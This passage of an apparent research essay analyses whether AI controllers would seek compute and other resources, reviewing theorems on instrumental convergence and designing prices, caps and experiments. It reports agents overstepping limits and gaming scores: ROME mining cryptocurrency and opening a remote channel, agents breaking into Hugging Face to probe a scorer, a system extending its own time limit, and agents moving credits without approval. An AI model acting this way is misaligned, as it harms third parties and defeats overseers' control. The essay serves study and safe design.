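*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent in a universe made up of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. Some actions yield more resources than they use. The agent's total utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to each region's final state, and it always follows the feasible plan with the highest total.

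Suppose the agent doesn't care at all about one region and can extract resources there without a permanent loss elsewhere. Solar panels are an example, because they eventually repay the energy used to make them. If those resources would let the agent do better in the other regions than it could without any additional resources, then every optimal plan takes something from the region it doesn't care about. An agent that cares a little about the region still takes the resources whenever they are worth more elsewhere than the most it could gain or lose from what happens in the region.

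A toy universe illustrates the result. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent scores points for bits set to 1, with a weight for each region. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. If a region has zero weight and the other regions have enough zeros to flip, the agent burns every bit in it, or all but one. If the region has a positive weight, the agent sets bits to 1 or burns them, and leaves at most one zero. Either way, it doesn't leave the region alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this to argue that the energy here is still worth something to a powerful system when there is plenty elsewhere, in response to people who expect such systems to ignore humans because of that plenty.

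The idle processor on a shared network is such a region. If the controller's objective includes a penalty of 1 for the other user's loss, the controller leaves the processor alone for one decision, because it would gain only 0.16, but takes it for seven decisions, because the gain reaches 1.12. Even a penalty equal to the full loss of 5 fails to deter it at 32 decisions, because the gain then exceeds 5.

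Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume an agent that finds the best plan without effort, so faster thinking has no value to it. They say their model can represent computing power only crudely, for example by letting the agent act more often once it holds certain resources. They suggest a model of bounded agents might reveal further convergent goals, including computing power. A model of a controller that includes its stock of hardware in the state is a small example of such a model, and the value of computing power follows from its equations.

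### Which options give an agent more power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and cares only about the final outcome. The model doesn't use regions or step-by-step rewards. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. The agent has more power if it can choose from a wider set of lotteries.

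Tarsney represents ignorance about the agent's goals by drawing its utilities at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, every region of possible utilities must have nonzero probability, and the agent must care about something with probability one.

Suppose one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another offers, and some more. An agent can't do worse on the larger branch, because its favourite lottery from the smaller one is there too. For some utilities, one of the extra lotteries is strictly better, so an agent with random utilities is more likely than not to choose the larger branch. If the larger branch extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability one. Whatever its favourite lottery on the smaller branch is, the larger branch has another that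 moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Such an agent would also accept some risk or loss to reach the larger branch.

If the controller in the two-answer example faces no penalty for computing but has time for only two computations, it can be right with any probability from 0.125 to 0.875. It reaches the low end by giving the answer it believes is wrong. A processor that fits ten computations into the same time widens the range to between about 0.0005 and 0.9995. Because the range widens at both ends, the processor helps a controller rewarded for right answers and one rewarded for wrong answers equally.

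Tarsney suggests that money, energy and compute can expand an agent's options in every direction, though he admits that this claim requires considerable idealisation. Free information never narrows its options either, since the agent can take the same action whatever it learns.

Real options rarely contain each other, because nearly every choice closes off something. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all of them and still predict what random agents are more likely to choose. His proof compares two kinds of influence. With four outcomes, they look like this:

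| Influence | Utility if three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | Utility if one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome and leave the rest equally likely | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leave the rest at 1/6 each | 5/6 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please does better by ruling out the one outcome it considers bad, while one that is hard to please does better by promoting the one outcome it considers good. We therefore can't predict which kind of influence an agent will choose by asking which gives it more power, unless we know something about its goals.

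This matters less for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such power is useful for almost any goal. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to have relatively little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other valuable things.

### Thorstad's objections, and how far a reply can go

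Thorstad raises three objections to Turner and colleagues' argument, and he thinks many of his points extend to later theorems built on their model. His first objection is that their theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while the catastrophic argument also requires that agents seize resources, which remains an unproved conjecture. They also define power as the ability to achieve goals, which an agent could seek for a purpose such as saving whales.

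He then replaces the model's single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. With ten Dreamland states and two in the room from the earlier example, entering Dreamland is best for ten twelfths of the assignments. If the counting argument is sound, designers can remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead value all those states much alike, the number of states doesn't predict behaviour, and it didn't predict shutdown avoidance either.

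Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, and robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways to reassign those numbers make a crime the best choice, but this doesn't show that he is lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing could not easily have produced the reassigned values.

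The best reply to Dreamland is to compare options without counting states. Tarsney's basic comparison requires only that one set of lotteries contain the other, and adding sheep-counting states to the model doesn't affect whether it does. But this comparison can't rank most choices. It would leave Dreamland and the room unranked, for example, since each offers something that the other lacks.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) supports a partial reply to Thorstad's objection about permuted values. It extends the theorems from optimal agents to a wide range of decision procedures that can be redirected by changing their parameters, and shows that a larger share of parameter settings leads to power-seeking as more power is at stake. Useful training processes are often redirectable in this way, so the permutations represent other things the same process could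 have produced. But the result still only counts settings, and doesn't address Thorstad's point that we need to know how likely a competent designer is to arrive at each one.

Another reply avoids distributions over goals. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* found that randomly selected desires only bias an agent's choices, for example towards those that leave less to chance. *The Veto Variable* (2026) responds by arguing, from premises about the agent persisting over time, that human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. Someone who uses this argument doesn't need to assume a distribution over goals, but has to defend its premises for the particular system.

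Thorstad is right that none of the theorems establishes Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Tarsney claims only that the instrumental convergence thesis contains an element of truth. They disagree more about how strong the case must be before we should worry. Thorstad wants a strong argument for such a strong claim, while Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

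### A controller with a fixed objective

Most of this dispute concerns agents whose goals are unknown, whereas a metareasoning controller's designer wrote down its objective. Reassigning its rewards would produce controllers rewarded for wrong answers or for owning no processors, which nobody is likely to build. The theorems' averages over goals therefore have little bearing on a controller whose objective is known.

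The generality comes from the questions instead. In the earlier comparison of four kinds of question, hardware that cut the cost of a computation from 0.1 to 0.02 raised the value of a decision by 0.16, 0.32, 0.30 and 0. None of these gains is negative, so free hardware doesn't hurt the controller on any mix of the four. If they are equally common, the average gain is 0.195, so six decisions are enough on average to recover a hardware price of 1. Neither the designer nor the controller needs to know which questions will come up.

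*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the underlying principle that adding policies cannot lower the best achievable value if every existing policy remains available at its old value. Free hardware that the controller may leave unused meets this condition, because the controller can still reach every outcome it could reach before. The principle doesn't guarantee any gain, and it applies only to the best policy. A learned policy can get worse with more options, as some language models did on easy arithmetic when given a calculator.

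The condition also fails if owning the hardware changes how others behave. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) makes an exception to convergence for cases where other agents respond to an agent's goals or other properties. For example, people might stop answering the controller's queries once they see how many machines it has. The options it already had would then be worth less, and it could be worse off with the hardware even if the hardware was free.

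If the hardware has a price, buying it gives the controller some options and removes others. The controller can get better answers, but it can no longer get any answer and still have its whole budget left. Tarsney's comparison therefore doesn't rank having the hardware above or below not having it, and which is better depends only on the questions and the horizon.

### How much hardware is enough

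Thorstad's third claim depends on how much compute the controller will acquire, which is a separate question from whether it has a reason to acquire any. Suppose the controller can keep buying machines at a price of 1 each, and each machine cuts the cost of a computation to a fifth of what it was. For the original questions, where a computation succeeds half the time, the first machine is worth buying if the controller has at least 7 decisions ahead, the second if it has at least 32, and the third if it has at least 157. A controller with a million decisions ahead should buy only eight machines.

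This modest total depends on the questions being easy. If a computation reveals the answer only 2% of the time, one machine is worthless because guessing is still better than computing. Two machines reduce the average cost of an answer to 0.2, so computing is worth 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the pair produces a net gain over seven decisions. For questions five times harder still, the controller needs three machines before computing beats guessing, and 11 decisions for a net gain. If the controller faces questions of every difficulty, another machine would always make some harder questions worth computing. To predict how much compute a controller would acquire, a designer has to look at how hard the hardest questions it is rewarded for answering are, and how common they are.

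A single hard question can give a machine reason to acquire more compute. Benson-Tilsen and Soares recall Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, might turn the Earth into supercomputers. That machine has only one decision to make, but its objective doesn't count the resources it uses, so the spending limit doesn't restrain it.

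### Five questions to ask about an action

The designer can apply these arguments to a particular controller by asking:

1. Does the action's effect outlast the decision?
2. Do later decisions count in the objective?
3. Does the resource serve many kinds of question?
4. Are any of the action's effects unpriced?
5. Did someone select the policy for results that depend on outward actions?

Whether later decisions count and how someone selected the policy are facts about the controller, so they have the same answer for every action it can take. The other answers vary by action:

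| Action | Does the effect last? | Does it serve many questions? | Unpriced effects | If one decision counts | If many decisions count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a fixed archive | No | No, each reading serves one question | Hardly any | No reason to accumulate | No reason to accumulate |
| Run an experiment | Usually | Seldom | Often | Possible harm, but no reason to accumulate | Also a reason to experiment for later use |
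| Borrow hardware for one question | No, if the owner takes it back | Yes | Yes, if the loan is free | Worth up to the gain on this question | The same, question by question |
| Use a standing right to acquire hardware | Yes | Yes | Likely, such as delays to other users | Worth up to the gain on this question | Worth more the longer the horizon |

A controller has reason to acquire a resource before any particular question calls for it if the effect of acquiring it lasts, later decisions count toward the controller's objective, and the resource is useful for many questions. The convergence argument then applies to the controller, provided that acquiring the resource uses up less than the resource will save. If the controller actually optimises its objective, the argument applies to what it does as well as to what would help it.

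A controller has a reason to take a resource, even for one decision, if the resource helps answer many questions and has effects that the controller's objective doesn't count. That reason disappears once the controller knows the answer, so it has no incentive to stockpile the resource. But the amount it takes before then can be large, as Minsky's story shows.

Some features of a controller raise concern without showing that instrumental convergence arguments apply. A lasting effect may only be damage. For example, if an engineer breaks a beam in a test, it stays broken, but that doesn't help her break the next one. A long planning horizon is harmless if nothing the controller can do carries over from one decision to the next. Effects the controller doesn't account for are a good reason to stop an experiment, whether or not the experiment makes the controller more capable.

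How the policy was selected determines how far to trust the other answers. Suppose the documentation gives a controller a horizon of one decision, but its developers trained it on runs of ten questions and kept the policies with the highest total scores. Buying hardware at a price of 1 on the first question adds 0.6 to the total, so training favours policies that buy. The controller's effective horizon is therefore ten, despite the documentation. Turner describes a more extreme scenario, which he calls implausibly specific, in which agents learn to value resources for their own sake because acquiring them raised performance in training. If, instead of training the controller, a programmer solved the equations for one decision and installed the solution, the documented horizon is correct.

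An owner who grants a controller one loan after another has in effect given it a standing right. Each request may look like a one-off, so the designer should also check the whole pattern of requests that the rules allow.

### Other places to draw the line

The theorems don't support treating outward action as the point where convergence arguments begin to apply. Tarsney counts information as power even when an agent gets it by extracting more from evidence it already has. By that measure, a controller that only computes internally gains power with every useful computation, so his account doesn't place a boundary between internal computation and outward action. Drawing the line at outward action also groups reading an encyclopedia with buying a data centre. A cautious designer might still use this line because auditing it requires only a list of what the controller can reach, and because it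 is hard to evade by redescribing an objective.

A test based on lasting effects fits the theory better. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation needs goals that extend into the future, *The Veto Variable* starts from persistence, and the tendency in Turner and colleagues' example disappears when only the next step counts. A controller that loses its hardware after each question cannot accumulate any. However, this test would miss a controller that seizes every idle processor for an hour and then returns them all.

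The original controller is rewarded only for right answers and penalized for the computation it uses, and that is enough to make hardware valuable to it. This is a problem for the test some would use, which is that the arguments apply only when a system cares about outcomes in the world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares build their model on such preferences, and a controller that gains by making answer A true clearly has them. A defender of the test could reply that a reward for matching the world is already a preference about the world. But the test would then cover nearly every controller that acts outside its machine, and would do little to separate the safe ones from the rest.

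The remaining view is that the action alone can't determine whether instrumental convergence arguments apply. Two controllers may be able to buy the same hardware at the same price, but only the one with the longer horizon may have a reason to. Thorstad and Gallow similarly hold that, for agents in general, nobody can predict harmful power-seeking without substantive assumptions about what an agent is like and what it is after. This view is correct in theory for the controller, and the five questions put it into practice by covering the objective, the prices and the training as well as the action.

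This criterion requires someone to know the controller's objective. A designer who solved for the policy can rely on the stated horizon and prices, and can safely allow some outward actions. A designer who trained the policy, or an auditor who sees only its behaviour, may not know which horizon it acts on. For them, it can be better to draw a cruder line at lasting effects, or even at any outward action, because they can check for these without knowing what the controller is optimising.

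## Comparing the theory with trained systems

An auditor who doesn't know a trained system's horizon and prices has to infer them from how its behaviour changes with its circumstances. In the two-answer example, increasing the price of the faster hardware from 1 to 2 raises the number of decisions needed to justify it from 7 to 13.

A trained system supports the theory if it seeks information or compute because these improve its later reasoning, and seeks less of them when the price rises, the horizon shortens or the resource stops being useful. A single episode can't show this because there is nothing to compare it with. For the same reason, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Propensity Inference* that researchers should study changes in behaviour rather than raw rates. If a model resists shutdown in a test scenario, it may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the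 researchers may have found a prompt that produces odd behaviour, as they perhaps could for any behaviour they chose. Removing the threat of shutdown while keeping everything else the same helps to distinguish these explanations.

Several other explanations compete with the theory in most of the reported cases:

- The system may be imitating text from its training data.
- It may be trying out unusual actions during reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever led to a high score.
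- It may have learned that an action raises its score in a way its developers never intended.
- The environment may be misconfigured, so that the action looks necessary or permitted.

*Model Incrimination* argues that a worrying action can come from confusion, so behaviour alone doesn't establish that a model is misaligned.

### Early cases

In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine-learning experiments, had extended its own time limit. The extra time helped the system finish its experiment, so the change was useful in the sense the theory requires. But programmers routinely raise a time limit when a job runs over, and a model trained on their code could copy the habit. The system was also able to edit the limit itself. The case offers no comparison with a run in which extra time carried a penalty or the experiment didn't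 need it.

Other early evidence came from proxies for resource seeking, in which no model was gathering information or compute for later use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on deceptive AI, mentions models that altered the board when losing to a strong chess program, and models that overwrote a shutdown command while working through maths problems. According to *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), later analysis traced much of the shutdown result to ambiguous instructions.

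### ROME and the cryptocurrency mining

A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba developed ROME, an open-source language model that writes code and uses software tools over many steps. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes what happened while ROME was practising tasks for reinforcement learning.

The warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall rather than from the training records. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a network misconfiguration or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, with no clear pattern in time, so the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own logs. The traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools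 and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had initiated the calls. In one episode, it opened a remote-access channel to an outside address. It also mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors that the team had set aside for training.

None of this was requested in the prompts or required by the tasks. *Let It Flow* calls these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools autonomously under reinforcement learning. The phrase is hard to interpret, because an instrumental action serves a further goal, while a side effect doesn't. The developers don't name a goal that the mining served. Journalists who covered the story in March 2026 were more willing to suggest one. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the mining with the warning that powerful AI systems will have convergent instrumental goals, and Axios' *This AI agent freed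 itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) noted that cryptocurrency gives agents a way into the economy.

The mining is weak evidence that the agent was acquiring compute for reasoning. Mining uses up compute, and here it diverted processors from training. A controller acquiring compute for its later decisions would have used those processors for its own computations.

ROME's training scored each attempt at a task separately and ran each task in its own sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent's actions. Mined coins could buy compute later, but they could raise an attempt's score only if the agent spent them on something useful before that attempt ended. Mining would therefore have been of little use to a policy that optimised this score.

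Imitation is a more plausible explanation. ROME's developers trained it on code from about a million public repositories and on tasks adapted from terminal sessions in developer forums. This material plausibly includes instructions for mining and remote access, so the agent could have reproduced a familiar series of commands without having any use for the result. Exploration may also have contributed, since the violations occurred irregularly. But mining takes several coordinated steps, so random choices alone could hardly have produced it.

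If the agent was exploiting the reward, attempts that included mining should have scored higher than others, and mining should have become more common during training. The developers warn elsewhere in the paper that faulty tests can reward flawed attempts, but they don't connect this with the mining. A hole in the sandbox must have let the agent do these things, but it doesn't explain why the agent did them. Imitation combined with exploration seems the most likely explanation. Checking this would require knowing how many attempts included mining and how they scored.

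### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had a much clearer use for what they were looking for. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research learned from six days at OpenAI.

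Many of the agents had impossible tasks, because nobody could have retrieved the flag through the flaw in question. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. By then they could work out the flag for any task without exploiting anything. But they had read the paper on the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other runs, which might show how the scorer worked. They got in using credentials they found online and weaknesses in the site's software.

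METR concluded that the attack seemed primarily motivated by understanding the scorer rather than by stealing answer keys. In the theory's terms, this was information gathering with serious outside effects. Suppose passing is worth 1, failing is worth 0, and an agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to the transcript check failing its submission. Submitting the flag is then worth 0.1, and a guaranteed way past the check would add 0.9. This calculation leaves out the damage to Hugging Face. The agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

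OpenAI had not actually implemented the check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had worked out, so learning more about the scorer had no value. A controller estimates the value of information from its own beliefs, so a false belief about how its work will be scored can make almost any amount of investigation seem worthwhile.

One part of the incident resembles the response to usefulness that the theory predicts. An agent that coordinated much of the group's work told other agents to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the programs they had to exploit. After they found none, the coordinating agent appeared to abandon the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

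Another part of the agents' behavior fits the theory badly. Some agents ran tests that were likely to ruin their own tasks, to get information for the others. The agents that recruited them looked for volunteers with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. Such volunteers gave up little by running the tests, but a controller that counts only its own score gains nothing from information that arrives after its run has ended. METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers. Either training had given them an objective wider than their own scores, or they were imitating the way people cooperate.

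Reward exploitation best explains the incident, because the agents wrote in their reasoning that they were trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't complete. The environment also contributed, since honest work on an impossible task earned nothing and a shared software repository let the agents find one another. Random exploration can't account for hundreds of agents pursuing the same aim for days. These conclusions rest partly on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their behaviour. The investigators also relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

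The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR thinks such inquiries should ask, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs had strengthened the behaviour.

### Controlled tests

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran the controlled test that comes closest to the theory. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks in a simulated workspace. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is running out of cloud credits, and the agent can scale services down and request an extension, or move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, the agent has to submit a training job before a deadline and can use somebody else's higher-priority account to do so. A program determined from the state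 of the workspace whether the agent had taken the shortcut.

Each model attempted each task three times under eight conditions, which makes 210 runs per condition. The counts below follow from the total and the differences that the researchers report:

| Condition | Shortcut | Official procedure | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Forbidden, useful | Works | 4 |
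| Monitoring | Forbidden, useful | Works | 6 |
| Vague policy | Unclear, useful | Works | 14 |
| Critical stakes | Forbidden, useful | Works | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | Forbidden, useful | Works | 3 |
| Permission | Permitted, useful | Works | 17 |
| Permission without usefulness | Permitted, useless | Works | 1 |
| Blocked procedure | Forbidden, useful | Blocked | 37 |

The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Three tasks, including the cloud-credit task, produced 73 of the cases. Four others, including the borrowed-account task, produced the remaining 13, so the rate of acquiring compute depends heavily on the form the opportunity takes.

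The comparison between the two permitted conditions is the most relevant to the theory. Permission was the same in both, but the count fell from 17 to 1 when the shortcut no longer helped with the task. If the models sought credits and accounts for their own sake, more of them should have taken them even then. The drop also counts against imitation and random exploration as complete explanations, since neither predicts such a sharp response to usefulness. Because each run was a single short task, we can't tell from this comparison whether the models would collect resources for later tasks.

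Blocking the official procedure raised the number of runs in which agents took the shortcut from 4 to 37. This also fits the theory, because the shortcut was then the only way to finish and gained nearly the full value of the task. Agents still did not take it in 173 of the 210 runs. With the cloud-credit procedure blocked and 500 credits still missing, GLM-5.1 transferred the credits and noted that the finance department would reconcile the accounts later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped.

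Raising the stakes had no effect, but the official procedure still worked in that condition. An agent that can finish the task properly gains little from the shortcut, however much the task matters. High stakes would therefore be a fair test of the theory only if the procedure were also blocked.

In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, the wording of the instructions made a large difference. With the procedure blocked, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs on the three tasks with the most cases. Each of three changes cut this to 4: an official way to report the blockage, which counted as completing the task; a general reminder to report problems instead of breaking policy; and a prompt that spelled out the relevant rule. The reporting route changed what the agent could achieve honestly, while the other two changed only the instructions. There were too few runs to rule out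 a moderate difference between the three.

In a much larger study, Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measured how strongly incentives and instructions affect models' behavior. They built 11 scenarios in which a model could act against its operators' wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of the scenarios independently and collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. Six features were strategic, meaning they affected whether the unwanted action would serve a goal. The others included explicit instructions not to misbehave, irrelevant filler text and the date.

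Their statistical model adds up the effects of the features on the odds of the unwanted action:

odds = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b is the starting level for a given model and scenario, and each c is the contribution of one feature. Odds suit rare behaviour better than percentage points, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%.

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that strategic and non-strategic features explained behaviour about equally well. It puts the strategic share at 30% to 70% for many of the models, but notes that a different choice of features could have produced a different split. Giving the model a goal, or implying that its operators had conflicting aims, raised the odds of the unwanted action by a factor of roughly 1.5. The feature closest to usefulness, whether the action would achieve its intended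 result, was not among the four with the largest effects. These results support the theory less strongly than the comparison between permitted shortcuts does. But the scenarios mostly involved suppressing messages or misreporting, and the one about graphics processors concerned an email on a purchasing decision, not compute that the model could use itself.

Adding a long-term goal made an even larger difference in *SchemeArena* (2026), which tests for scheming, or acting covertly against the wishes of the people in charge. Without a stated goal or any pressure, four models schemed in 22% to 32% of cases. With an explicit long-term goal, they schemed in 74% to 81%. Because the comparison adds both a goal and a long horizon, it can't show whether the longer horizon made the models more dangerous or the goal did. The test also measures covert behaviour, which an agent can show without acquiring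 anything.

A system may ignore prices because it lacks the skill to respond to them. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave language models a set of problems and one budget to share among them. When the budget was tight, most of the models missed problems it could have covered, most commonly because they had used it on other problems. Many did not change strategy after seeing the results of their tool calls. If an auditor raises the price of compute and such a model's behaviour does not change, the auditor has learned little about why the model seeks compute. Training can teach a model to respond to price, as it did with the tool-calling model that learned to make fewer calls under a penalty, but the training itself imposed that price.

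### A proposed experiment

None of these tests varies the price of compute, the number of later tasks and the usefulness of the resource together. The predictions of the experiment proposed below are untested.

Each run would give an agent a known number of similar reasoning problems, and its score would be the number of right answers minus everything it spends. Before the first problem, it could buy a faster processor through an ordinary tool, with full permission, and keep it until the end of the run. With the figures from the two-answer example, where the processor saves 0.16 per problem, an ideal controller would choose as follows:

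| Problems in the run | Price 0.5 | Price 1 | Price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Don't buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| 5 | Buy | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| 10 | Buy | Buy | Don't buy |
| 20 | Buy | Buy | Buy |

A matching set of runs would use problems that a faster processor can't help with, such as questions about facts that the agent can only look up. The ideal controller would never buy a faster processor for these problems.

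*RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that do AI research, already has some of the features the proposal requires. It charges each use of its services to a budget, reports the cost to the agent, and lets the experimenter vary the budget while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. The proposal also requires a purchase that lasts, a known number of tasks and a reward for unspent money.

The explanations make different predictions about what a trained system would buy:

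| Explanation | If the price rises | If more problems are coming | If the processor is useless | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It values compute for later reasoning | Buys less | Buys more | Doesn't buy | The pattern survives a change of wording |
| It imitates training text | Little change | Little change | Still buys | Purchases change with the wording |
| It is exploring | Little change | Little change | Sometimes buys | Purchases become rarer as training goes on |
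| It exploits the reward | Buys less only if the scorer charges for it | Buys more only if the scorer pays for it | Buys if the scorer gives credit for it | Purchases stop after retraining with a corrected scorer |
| It misunderstands the environment | Little change | Little change | Still buys | Purchases stop once the instructions are clear |

A system that exploits its reward looks the same as one that values compute when the scorer rewards only right answers and penalizes everything else. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to train a copy of the system with a deliberately faulty scorer, such as one that gives a little credit for owning a processor, and see whether that copy acquires processors it can't use.

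Because models manage budgets badly, the experiment also needs a purchase unrelated to compute, which could be a discount pass that costs the same as the processor and saves the same amount on each problem. A system that buys both at the wrong times is probably bad at investing in general. If it buys the pass sensibly but buys processors when they won't save enough to cover their cost, it has some tendency specific to compute, and the further checks can help find the cause.

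If the prompt states the score, a system that responds to price and horizon may only be following instructions, which shows competence but is little evidence of what its training has made it pursue. So the experimenter should also train two copies without describing the score, one on single problems and the other on runs of 20, and offer each a processor at a price of 1 before a single problem. If only the copy trained on runs of 20 buys it, that copy is acting on the horizon of its training. The answers to the five questions about an outward action depend on this effective horizon.

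Järviniemi and colleagues saw almost no unwanted behaviour in their early scenarios and had to adjust them until some appeared. If researchers tune a scenario only under the condition where they expect the behaviour, the behaviour will tend to be rarer under every other condition because of regression to the mean. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by testing each adjustment on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models. The same precaution would work here. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* also warns that test environments can be contrived in many ways, so the purchase should look like an ordinary part of the job.

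Each model completes 1,200 runs, with 50 in each of 24 conditions (two sets of 12). With 50 runs per condition, a gap of about 20 percentage points between two conditions would be distinguishable from chance. That is sensitive enough to detect a choice that should shift from almost never to almost always.

Letting a system buy compute doesn't test whether it would take compute it has no right to. The experimenter could add runs in which an idle processor belongs to another user in the simulation and costs the agent nothing. In the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, agents took a forbidden shortcut in only about 2% of runs when the official procedure worked. At that rate, 50 runs would produce one case on average, so the experimenter would need to do thousands of these runs or block the official procedure.

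## Setting prices, horizons and permissions

When writing a controller's objective, a designer can choose which outward actions the controller has, the price of each, how much it may spend, what it keeps between decisions, how far ahead it looks and whether it needs approval. The two-answer example quantifies the gain or loss from each choice.

### Which outward actions to allow

A ban is the easiest choice to audit. It sacrifices whatever the action would have added to the controller's decisions:

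| Forbidden action | Situation | Value per decision if allowed | Value if forbidden | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query a perfect source at 0.05 | Computing can find the answer | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Query a perfect source at 0.05 | No computation can find the answer | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Run a decisive experiment at 0.3 | Computing may be useless (probability 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.555 | 0.145 |
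| Buy hardware at 1 | One decision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Buy hardware at 1 | Ten decisions | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Buy hardware at 1 | 100 decisions | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The figure for experiments is based on a full cost of 0.3. If the experiment also interrupts a service, as in the earlier version, the full cost is 0.6 and banning experiments gains 0.155 per decision.

Imposing two bans together can lose more than the sum of what each loses alone. Suppose the controller faces 20 decisions and can either buy hardware for 1 or query a perfect source at 0.1 per question. With both available, it buys the hardware and gets 18.2 in total. Without the hardware, it queries every time and gets 18. Without the source, it gets 18.2, and without either, it gets 16. Imposing both bans therefore loses 2.2, although a designer who tested them one at a time would expect to lose 0.2.

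### What to charge

The price of an allowed action should include the fee, the delay and the expected harm to everyone else.

Rare harms are easy to leave out of the price of an experiment. Suppose one experiment in ten interrupts a service and does harm worth 3, and the rest do none. The expected harm is 0.3, so the price should rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and at that price the controller should not experiment. But a designer who watches ten trial runs has a 35% chance of seeing no harm, and may then leave the price at 0.3.

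A flat price also fails when harm grows with use. Suppose ten controllers share a pool of ten processors. They can take eight without affecting anyone, but the ninth and tenth each delay other work and do harm worth 5. If the designer charges the average harm, which is 1 per processor, controllers with one decision ahead take none, though eight of them could each have gained 0.16 harmlessly. Controllers with ten decisions ahead take all ten, and the last two processors do harm worth 10 for a gain of 3.2. The designer should instead charge for the harm that taking the next processor would do.

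Even a correct price allows the controller to cause harm when it estimates that the benefit exceeds the price. If the people affected have a right to refuse, the designer needs a rule that requires their permission.

### A spending cap for each decision

A cap on spending limits the damage from a mistaken objective and hardly interferes with ordinary computing. If the controller may spend at most 0.5 on a question, it can do at most five computations. This cap lowers the controller's value only from 0.80 to 0.79, because few runs need more than five computations.

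The cap also blocks a single payment of 1 for hardware, but not three instalments of 0.34. If the seller delivers after the first instalment, a controller with ten decisions ahead saves 1.6 and pays 1.02 without exceeding the cap. Because the cap applies to each decision separately, the total a controller may spend grows with the number of decisions, and a controller with a long horizon has a reason to spread its spending across them.

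A cap on the total cost doesn't solve this. Over ten decisions, computing on the old machine costs 2 on average, while buying the hardware and computing on it costs 1.4. Any cap high enough to allow ordinary computing therefore also allows the purchase.

The designer can instead cap what the controller holds, for example at one extra machine. A second machine would save a further 0.032 per decision, so over 100 decisions this cap gives up a net 2.2. The cap has to apply to all copies of the controller combined, since 100 copies with one extra machine each would hold 100 extra machines.

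### Whether compute persists

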